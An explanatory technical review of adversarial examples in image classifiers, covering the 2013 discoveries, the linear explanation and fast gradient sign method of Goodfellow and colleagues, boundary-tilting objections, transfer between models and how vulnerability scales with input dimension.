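# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and face recognition: the linear explanation and transfer between models

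## Image classifiers and the discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly. In the standard case, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and shifts its pixel values by amounts too small to notice. The network then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. Face recognition networks, which compare faces instead of sorting pictures into classes, have the same weakness. The best-known account of the cause is the linear explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which attributes the errors to the nearly linear way networks respond to inputs with very many dimensions. The paper also uses this account to explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another.

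### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image gives three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Software usually rescales the stored values, which range from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 1. The list can be written as a vector x, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per value.

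Most of the experiments use one of a few public collections. MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits, each a grey image of 784 values. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs of vehicles and animals in ten classes, with 3,072 values each. ImageNet, in its usual competition version, has more than 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the inputs are far larger. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) attacked an ImageNet network that takes 146,523 values per image.

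The network passes x through a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights are the bulk of the network's parameters, written θ. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

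pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier's logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the answer is "cat". If the first two logits become 1.4 and 1.6, the answer changes to "dog", with a probability of 49% against 41% for "cat".

The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network is on an image x whose true label is y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label, which is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the example, where the true label is "cat", the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.90. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the training images, using the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases.

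An attacker uses the same loss but holds θ fixed and changes x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value. A large positive entry means that slightly brightening the pixel raises the loss a lot, and a large negative entry means that slightly darkening it does. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest from x, but it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x. How far from x the loss keeps following that slope is an empirical question, and much of the later dispute is about it.

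### The terms of an attack

The perturbation η is the change that the attacker adds, so that the network receives x + η. The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. The max norm, ‖η‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The 2-norm, ‖η‖₂, is the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Adding 0.01 to every value of an MNIST digit gives a max norm of 0.01 and a 2-norm of 0.28. Adding 0.28 to a single pixel gives the same 2-norm but a max norm 28 times larger. Neither norm closely matches how people see changes in an image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the max norm is the same whether a change is made to one corner pixel or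 to the entire picture.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack he does not, but he can train his own model, called the surrogate model, compute a perturbation on it, and try the altered image on the model he wants to fool, called the attacked model. If the image fools the attacked model too, the adversarial example has transferred. A black-box attacker rarely knows nothing about the attacked model, as Biggio and Roli (2017) stress in *Wild Patterns*. For example, someone attacking a classifier of animal photographs knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on photographs of animals.

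### The experiments of 2013

The idea of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. In 2013 Biggio's group used gradients to fool nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. The group also showed that such inputs transfer to a model of the same type trained on different data.

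Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also found adversarial examples, though they had not set out to study security. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to visualise what a deep network had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the altered image looked the same as the original. ICLR (2024), the machine-learning conference that had accepted the paper ten years earlier, named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

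Their attack is white-box and targeted. Take a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and look for the perturbation with the smallest 2-norm that makes the network answer l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a substitute under the same limits on the pixels:

c‖η‖ + J(θ, x + η, l)

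The first term penalises the size of η. The second is the loss computed against the wrong label l, so it falls as the probability of l rises. The constant c sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If c is too high, η stays tiny and the classifier keeps the original label, and if it is too low, η is larger than necessary. A search over c finds a workable compromise. For each value of c, a standard optimisation routine called box-constrained L-BFGS minimises the sum of the two terms, estimating curvature from successive gradients and keeping each pixel within its limits. The method was slow because it needed many gradient computations per image.

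The method worked in essentially every case tested. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows randomly chosen photographs of unrelated things, all of which AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled "ostrich" after the change. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, so the typical change was less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

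The perturbations could fairly be called invisible in those photographs, but less so in the MNIST digits, where they averaged around 0.06 for most of the models, or about 16 brightness steps. Tabacof and Valle repeated the procedure on their own networks and also found the changes to digits larger and easier to see. The perturbations to digits were still small compared with the random noise needed to cause comparable damage, because a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. Perturbations of average size 0.063 reduced one MNIST network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, left accuracy at 51%.

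The other surprise was transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained several MNIST classifiers, computed perturbations on each, and fed the altered digits to the rest. Some of the classifiers were plain linear ones, a single layer of weighted sums followed by a softmax, with a lighter or heavier penalty on large weights. Others had two hidden layers, and one took its features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. This is a selection from the error rates that Szegedy and colleagues report:

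| Perturbation computed on | Average distortion | Errors: linear, light penalty | Errors: two layers of 100 units | Errors: two layers of 200 units | Errors: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
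| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

These results are weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. Digits altered to fool the network with layers of 100 units fooled the larger version only 6.6% of the time. That is still well above chance, since stronger random noise caused no errors on the same network. The examples that transfer best, made for the heavily penalised linear classifier, also have perturbations more than twice as large as most of the others, and the table does not show how much of their success is due to size alone.

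Szegedy and colleagues also tested how the size of a perturbation affects its transfer between models. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained two networks with different architectures on the first half, and a third network with the same architecture as the first on the second half. Perturbations computed on the first network, at their original size of about 0.06, fooled the second network 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. When the same perturbations were scaled up to 0.1 without changing their direction, the rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused error rates under 3%.

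This makes sense because the attack searches for the smallest change that flips the surrogate's answer, so it stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary. Another network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify the image correctly. A larger change in the same direction fools both. Biggio and Roli make a related criticism of minimal perturbations in general, which is that they measure how sensitive a model is, whereas a real attacker would use the largest perturbation allowed to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

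### Rare pockets and extreme nonlinearity

Szegedy and colleagues found that their networks did well on test images, yet for virtually every test image there was a very similar image that they misclassified. They suggested, only as a possible explanation, that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, but also "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies close to every image.

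Tanay and Griffin built a toy classifier that shows the idea is at least coherent. It labels real numbers as positive or negative, and its only errors are on the rational numbers, all of which it gets wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability one, so the classifier gets a perfect test score. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and each of them is an adversarial example. The analogy lacks a mechanism, since nobody would design such a rule and it is hard to see why training would produce one.

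Most people attributed adversarial examples to the nonlinearity of deep networks. A network with many nonlinear layers and millions of parameters can, in principle, fold its decision boundary into almost any shape between the training points, and an overfitted one might well do so. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described the current speculation in similar terms, as extreme nonlinearity, perhaps made worse by too little regularisation and model averaging. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow later set out to correct a list of popular myths that included both this explanation and the idea of "small pockets".

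Some security researchers had just drawn the opposite conclusion. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, got only 0.025% of their examples past it, and attributed this to its nonlinearity. But they had used an attack suited to linear models, and a gradient-based attack later defeated nonlinear detectors too.

In November 2014 the statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon. His *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* question overfitting as an explanation, since the networks did well on held-out images and so were not overfitting in any obvious sense. He was also dissatisfied with the paper's upper bound on how much a network can magnify a small change in its input, because an upper bound permits a large change in the output without showing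 that one occurs. David Choi, a member of the group, wondered whether the effect might be generic in very high dimensions, where most of the volume of a body lies close to its surface and most points are therefore close to some boundary.

Nonlinearity also does not seem necessary for adversarial examples. The lightly penalised linear classifier in the table has no hidden layers to make it nonlinear, yet it failed at an average distortion of 0.062, between the values for the two networks with hidden layers.

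Two years later, Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial images lie in thin pockets, which a little random noise would move them out of. They took 125 adversarial images for each of three models, added noise at a range of strengths, and checked a hundred noisy copies of each image at every strength. Moving all the images out of the adversarial regions took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, most clearly on ImageNet, although clean images withstood noise better still. Because random noise has no preferred direction, the test shows that the adversarial regions are wide in most directions, but it could miss a few in which they are thin. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial images are distributed like the rational numbers.

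Transfer was the hardest thing for the old view to explain. It held that each network folds its boundary in its own intricate way and makes its mistakes at scattered, very precise locations. Goodfellow and colleagues ask why several such networks would misclassify the same altered image and often give it the same wrong label. Szegedy's third network shared no training images with the first, yet it misclassified 43% of the digits carrying the first network's enlarged perturbations.

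## The argument for linear models: many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy start with linear classifiers, where the effect of a perturbation can be calculated exactly. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the products, and compares the total with a cutoff. If x is the vector of pixel values and w is the vector of weights, the total is w·x, called the score below. The argument has five steps.

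1. Image files have limited precision. An ordinary file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer for x and x + η whenever every entry of η is smaller than that.
2. The perturbation changes a linear model's score by exactly w·η, because w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.
3. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is η = ε·sign(w). Each pixel adds its own product to the total regardless of the others, so the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by the full ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount.
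4. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For n inputs whose weights have mean magnitude m, that is εmn.
5. This rise grows in proportion to n. The budget ε limits each pixel separately, so it does not grow at all.

With enough inputs, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary picture. If an image contains a faint pattern that matches the model's weights and a much stronger one that does not, the score depends on the faint one.

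### A worked example, and why random noise does so little

An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values. If a linear model's weights all have magnitude 0.05 and each pixel can change by at most 0.25, then each pixel can change the score by up to 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. When all these contributions have the same sign, they add up to as much as 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8.

If the direction of each pixel's 0.25 change is instead chosen by coin toss, the contributions are still 0.0125 each in size, but about half are negative, so they mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784, or 0.35. If the model converts scores into probabilities with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a digit with a score of 4.9 is classified with 99.3% confidence. The aligned perturbation can lower the score to −4.9 and the confidence to 0.7%. The random perturbation would reach the decision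 boundary, a score of 0, only if its sum fell 14 standard deviations below the mean.

The ratio between the two effects is εmn / εm√n = √n. It is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 194 for a 112-by-112-pixel colour photograph of a face, which has 37,632 values. This would help explain why random noise did so little damage in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

It also follows that training on noise is inefficient, because the noise has an expected effect of zero on the score and moves it the right way about half the time. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on a maxout network, a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Trained without noise, such a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits at a budget of 0.25. It misclassified 86.2% after training with a random change of plus or minus 0.25 at every pixel, and 90.4% after training with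 noise spread evenly between those limits.

The example doesn't match the first step of the argument, however, because its budget of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, far above the precision of the file. At a budget of 1/255, the aligned change would be only 0.15, too little to matter for any but the most doubtful digits. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the larger budget in a footnote, saying that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to tolerate changes of that size, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This defence is fair, but it relies on human eyesight, and the point about file precision doesn't apply to the MNIST experiments. It would matter for the face photograph, where a change of 1/255 per value adds up to 7.4 with weights of 0.05. But this assumes, without justification, that a model with 48 times as many inputs has weights just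 as large.

### Logistic regression on 3s and 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the argument on logistic regression, training it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model adds a constant b to w·x and passes the sum through σ to get the probability of one of the two digits. Label that digit y = 1 and the other y = −1. The loss on an image is

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)).

The image enters this formula only through the margin, y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The most damaging perturbation is therefore the one that lowers the margin most, η = −yε·sign(w). It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, or mn in the earlier notation.

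The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, produces this perturbation. FGSM relies on an approximation for deep networks, but it is exact for logistic regression, where no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the model's error rate on digits from 1.6% to 99%. Since every image loses the same amount of margin, 99% of the digits must have had a margin below 0.25‖w‖₁.

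The same reasoning gives the loss for a model trained on worst-case images, as in adversarial training. Each margin is smaller by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss becomes

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Goodfellow and colleagues print a version in which y also multiplies ε‖w‖₁. That version is correct for y = 1, but for the other digit, where y = −1, it would make the attack lower the loss.

The formula resembles L1 weight decay, a standard way to discourage large weights, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss:

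ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁.

Unlike weight decay, the adversarial penalty is inside ζ. The slope of ζ at z is σ(z), so the pressure to shrink ‖w‖₁ is ε multiplied by σ(ε‖w‖₁ − margin). If an image's margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁ by 5, the σ factor is 0.007 and the pressure almost disappears. Weight decay applies the same pressure, λ, whatever the margins are. But if a model cannot reach such margins, the adversarial penalty stays close to full strength and makes the underfitting worse, so it is not always the weaker of the two.

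With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage from adversarial perturbations even more. It penalises the classes' weight vectors as if an attacker could push against each one separately, but a single perturbation usually cannot align with all of them at once. The overestimate is larger still in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks on adversarial digits with a perturbation budget of 0.25. But an L1 weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundred times smaller, left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but gave no regularisation benefit.

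### Tanay and Griffin's objections

Tanay and Griffin accept that w·η grows with the number of inputs, n, but object that w·x grows too. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, both quantities grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays the same. The ratio matters because a change of 9.8 would outweigh a typical score of 5 but have little effect on a typical score of 500.

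Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added a little random noise to both versions. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%, and their weights looked alike. Tanay and Griffin measured perturbations by the 2-norm, so they moved the images along w rather than along its signs. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The second figure is larger only because the 2-norm accumulates over more pixels. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, or roughly 40 brightness steps, and the digits looked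 equally altered at both sizes.

A second experiment used two invented classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach this model's boundary, and people also see that image as halfway between the classes. Going further produces an image that belongs to the other class. No small change fools this model, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

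Tanay and Griffin also argue that the adversarial digits differ in kind from the photographs that made the subject famous. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that the weights of their logistic regression were not readily recognisable as having to do with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagree, because they found that the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 closely resembles the weights. The perturbation to the digits is plainly visible and consists of broad, smooth strokes, while the perturbation for GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, is invisible and looks like static. They find it unsurprising that a simple model confuses two digits when someone visibly adds the difference between them, and they argue that this does not explain why a much better model fails on changes nobody can see.

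These objections may not deserve equal weight. People still read the altered 3s as 3s, so linear models do have adversarial examples in the ordinary sense. This is consistent with the weaker claim by Goodfellow and colleagues, that a linear model *can* have them if it has enough inputs. However, the half-image experiment refutes their stronger claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause them. Something about the data or the training must also contribute.

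### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin propose that the missing factor is the angle of the boundary. Real images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Imagine two groups of coins on a table, with a sheet of card standing upright between them. If the card tilts until it is almost flat, with its bottom edge still in place, it still separates the coins perfectly, but a coin now needs to rise only slightly to touch it. Because all the coins lie on the table, their positions give no reason to prefer the upright card.

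Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by comparing a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The nearest-centroid boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. The deviation angle δ is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors.

Tanay and Griffin arrive at this angle by reflecting the average image of one class across the boundary. Adversarial examples are weakest when the reflection lands on the average of the other class. They are very strong when it lands almost where it started, because the boundary then passes very close to the first class. Adversarial strength is defined as the arctangent of the reflection's distance from the other class's average divided by its distance from the original average. When the boundary passes midway between the averages,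 this strength equals δ, and the distance from each average to the boundary is proportional to cos δ. At 60 degrees that distance is half what it is at δ = 0, and at 87 degrees it is about a twentieth.

Tilting the boundary can have almost no effect on accuracy. Tanay and Griffin work out a case with normally distributed data in which the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting from 9 degrees to 81 brings the boundary about six times closer to the data and changes the answer on only 0.2% of the images. Shalizi doubts that overfitting could be to blame when networks do well on held-out images. This result partly answers that doubt, because it shows that a boundary can be badly tilted with little effect on test accuracy.

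Training is most likely to tilt the boundary when it has noise to fit. Tanay and Griffin returned to the half-image problem and replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error. An SVM with suitable regularisation, which tolerates some mistakes on the training images, deviated by about 3 degrees and had only very weak adversarial examples. An SVM without regularisation had to classify every training image correctly, including the noise, and it did so with a deviation of about 87 degrees. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like static, much like those for GoogLeNet, although the classifier was still linear. A sympathetic reviewer could call this the most telling experiment in the paper, because it reproduces the look of the deep-network examples in a model simple enough to understand completely.

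On the real 3s and 7s, the deviation ranged from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees with the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. Some deviation is therefore needed for accuracy, since the nearest-centroid classifier is crude, and the rest comes from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Tanay and Griffin suspect that adversarial examples for deep networks come mostly from this overfitting, and that better regularisation could therefore in principle eliminate them.

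Their own results give reasons to doubt that a cure would be easy. Rescaling every pixel to have the same variance before training reduced the SVM's test error to 1.2%, but the deviation rose to about 86 degrees even with regularisation. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image almost never contain ink, so their variance is tiny, and the rescaling magnified them until they dominated the weights. Whitening, which equalises the variance along the data's principal directions, was worse still, because perturbations of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool the classifier. A penalty on the weights protects a model only if distances in the space where the penalty applies correspond to distances between images. Deep networks compute their own features, and distances between those features are not guaranteed to correspond to distances between images.

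### The unstated premise

Whether more inputs make a linear model easier to fool depends on a single ratio. The smallest change per pixel that takes an image to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

Doubling all the weights and the constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the size of the weights alone does not determine it. How the ratio changes depends on how fast the numerator grows compared with the denominator, mn.

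If each pixel in an image is replaced with 51 identical copies, and each copy keeps the original pixel's weight, the score w·x and ‖w‖₁ both become 51 times larger. If the bias b is also multiplied by 51, the attacker needs the same change per pixel as before. The data align with the weights as well as they did in the smaller image, so Tanay and Griffin are right that enlarging the image doesn't make the model more vulnerable.

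When the pixels vary independently and their variation is unrelated to the signs of the weights, their contributions to w·x largely cancel, and the typical size of the score grows only like √n. Since w·η grows like n, its ratio to w·x grows like √n. Suppose that each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.3 and that a classifier's average scores for its two classes lie three standard deviations of the score either side of the boundary, which is enough for about 99.9% accuracy. With 784 inputs, a change of 0.032 per pixel is enough to move an average score to the boundary. With 37,632 inputs, the change needed is 0.0046, little more than one brightness step. Real pixels are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how a classifier becomes vulnerable when it gets its accuracy by adding up many weak cues, each too faint to see.

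So the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues needs a sixth, unstated premise that the score on ordinary images grows more slowly than n as inputs are added. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) makes a closely related correction concerning the size of the weights. The original argument holds their mean magnitude m fixed while n increases. In practice, engineers choose a network's initial weights so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer, which requires magnitudes of about 1/√n for a unit with n inputs. The aligned change is then ε × n × 1/√n, or ε√n, while ordinary scores stay about the same size. Vulnerability should therefore grow with the square root of the number of inputs, not in direct proportion to it.

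Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this square-root growth holds for a broad class of deep networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. It makes sense that untrained networks behave like the unaligned case, since random weights have no relation to any image.

### Does the effect survive training?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. At each size, they trained networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters. Accuracy didn't change with size, but the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient, which corresponds to ‖w‖₁ in a linear model, grew like √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened this trend and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

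This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who also enlarged images but found no effect. A likely explanation is that the two kinds of training differ in how they treat directions in which the images never vary. Copied pixels are always equal, so weights that respond to differences between copies have no effect on ordinary images. In a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, every update is a combination of training images, so the random initial weights in those directions never change, and an attacker can exploit them. Regularisation in an SVM, by contrast, pushes these weights towards zero. Deep networks are more complicated, but consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. The gap grew like √n, as if the networks fell back on their initial behaviour away from the training data.

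Padding tests the same idea more cleanly, because constant pixels contain no information. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) describes experiments in which grey borders made networks trained on small images, such as photographs of clothing, easier to fool. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) frames the general point using codimension, the number of directions that lead away from the surface on which the data lie. A higher codimension gives an attacker more room, though some classification algorithms are less sensitive to it than others.

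None of this makes the vulnerability unavoidable. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged MNIST images by turning each pixel into a square block of identical pixels. Ordinary training again produced more vulnerable classifiers at larger sizes. But they proved that the best robustness any classifier could achieve, measured per pixel, is the same at every size, and they attributed the difference to weak training. With adversarial training, the 2-norm of the perturbation needed to fool the classifiers doubled each time the side of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts. They also found that CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels, with or without adversarial training, even though the two datasets have almost the same number of inputs (3,072 and 3,136). They conclude that the complexity of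 the images matters more than their dimension.

Copying pixels adds inputs without adding detail, whereas a better camera adds both. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) therefore shrank high-resolution photographs of seeds and food, along with AI-generated pictures, to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For the AI-generated pictures, the networks had to identify which generator made each one. The team trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, using four architectures and several defences. They then measured the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

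Between the smallest size and the largest, the change in brightness required for the most robust network at each size became about 2.4 times smaller on food and more than 4.5 times smaller on the AI-generated pictures. A √n rule would predict 6.25 times smaller. For an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used deep network, the required change on the generated pictures became about 11 times smaller, well beyond the prediction. The √n rule is therefore fairly reliable for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

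Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of high-dimensional data or in the networks. Part of the cause may be the number of pixels the attacker can change. One of their models resizes every picture to 224 by 224 before processing it, so the network itself always has the same number of inputs, yet the required change still shrank as the original pictures got larger. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) isolates this factor in networks that flag images unlike their training data. These networks work on CIFAR images enlarged from 32 by 32 to 384 by 384, and they were harder to fool when the attacker had to alter the image before enlargement than after it.

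## From linear models to deep networks: the fast gradient sign method and tests of local linearity

The argument so far concerns linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues extend it to deep networks by claiming that the networks in common use are close enough to linear that an attack designed for a linear model will also work on them.

### Networks built to behave linearly

Their reason is that engineers deliberately choose nearly linear units. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise, so its slope is always 1 or 0. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it is linear until a different sum becomes the largest. The LSTM, a unit for text and other sequences, carries its memory from one step to the next mostly by addition.

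These choices make training easier. Training passes gradients backwards through the network and multiplies them by the slope of each unit. The older sigmoid unit, which applies the S-shaped function σ, has a slope of at most 1/4, and the slope is nearly zero when the input is large. Ten layers of sigmoids therefore shrink a gradient at least a millionfold, unless large weights compensate. Engineers who still use sigmoids tune the network to keep most units in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.

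Goodfellow and colleagues think the linear behavior that makes a network easy to train also makes it easy to fool. They don't blame depth itself. A linear classifier cannot be flat anywhere unless it gives every image the same score, but a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function, including one that stays flat around every training image and changes only between them. A deep network could therefore resist small perturbations, but ordinary training does not require it to.

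### Deriving the attack

If a network is nearly linear around an image x, its tangent plane at x is a good substitute for the network itself. The loss after a perturbation η is then approximately

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This has the same form as the linear classifier's score, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation within a max-norm budget of ε is therefore

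η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

which is FGSM. The tangent plane predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁. The attack needs only one gradient computation per image, whereas Szegedy's method needed many.

Goodfellow and colleagues produced the field's best-known example by applying FGSM to a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet then labelled a gibbon. The attack changed each input value by at most 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. This is much closer than the changes to the MNIST digits were to the limit of file precision that the linear argument started from.

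The table gives their results on whole test sets, including three models that they used as controls.

| Model | Test set and budget | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
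| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST, 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST, 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |

On MNIST, the deep network misclassified slightly fewer adversarial images than the linear one, but with much higher confidence. The CIFAR-10 images were preprocessed so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the attack changed each value by a fifth of that. Goodfellow and colleagues also reliably produced adversarial examples by rotating the image vector by a small angle towards the gradient. They take the success of methods that need so little computation as evidence for the linear explanation.

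The derivation linearises the loss, but only the logits need to change linearly. In the earlier worked example, an attacker lowers a digit's score from 4.9 to −4.9, which raises its loss from 0.007 to 4.9. The tangent to the loss at the original digit predicts a rise of only 0.07, because the loss curve is almost flat where the model is confident. This prediction is too small by a factor of nearly 70, even though the model is exactly linear. FGSM still finds the best perturbation because it uses only the sign of each gradient component, not its size. The later tests are therefore best read as tests of whether the logits change linearly.

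### The controls

A radial basis function (RBF) network is a simple but highly nonlinear classifier. Each class has a template μ, and the probability of the class falls exponentially with the squared distance between the image and the template. The probabilities need not add up to one, so an image far from every template gets a low probability for every class, which amounts to predicting that no class is present. This is how the network's confidence in its mistakes could be as low as 1.2%. On clean digits its average confidence was 60.6%, so rejecting low-confidence answers would catch most of the altered digits.

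This is what the linear explanation predicts, but RBF networks, unlike linear ones, are curved and have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The experiment does not show which property helped. Goodfellow and colleagues do not report the network's error rate on clean digits, so it is unclear how many of its errors were due to the attack. They concede that RBF units generalise poorly because each responds only near a specific point. They also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every version curved enough to resist the attack had high training error. This fits the trade-off they propose, but it could also mean that nobody had yet found a good way to train such networks.

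Another possible explanation is that networks fail because they learn only to separate the classes, without learning what a digit looks like. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a generative model, the MP-DBM, a type of Boltzmann machine that learns to model the images themselves and can classify them without a separate classifier. It misclassified only 0.88% of clean digits but 97.5% of the altered ones. Generative training therefore does not guarantee resistance, though Goodfellow and colleagues note that another generative model might resist.

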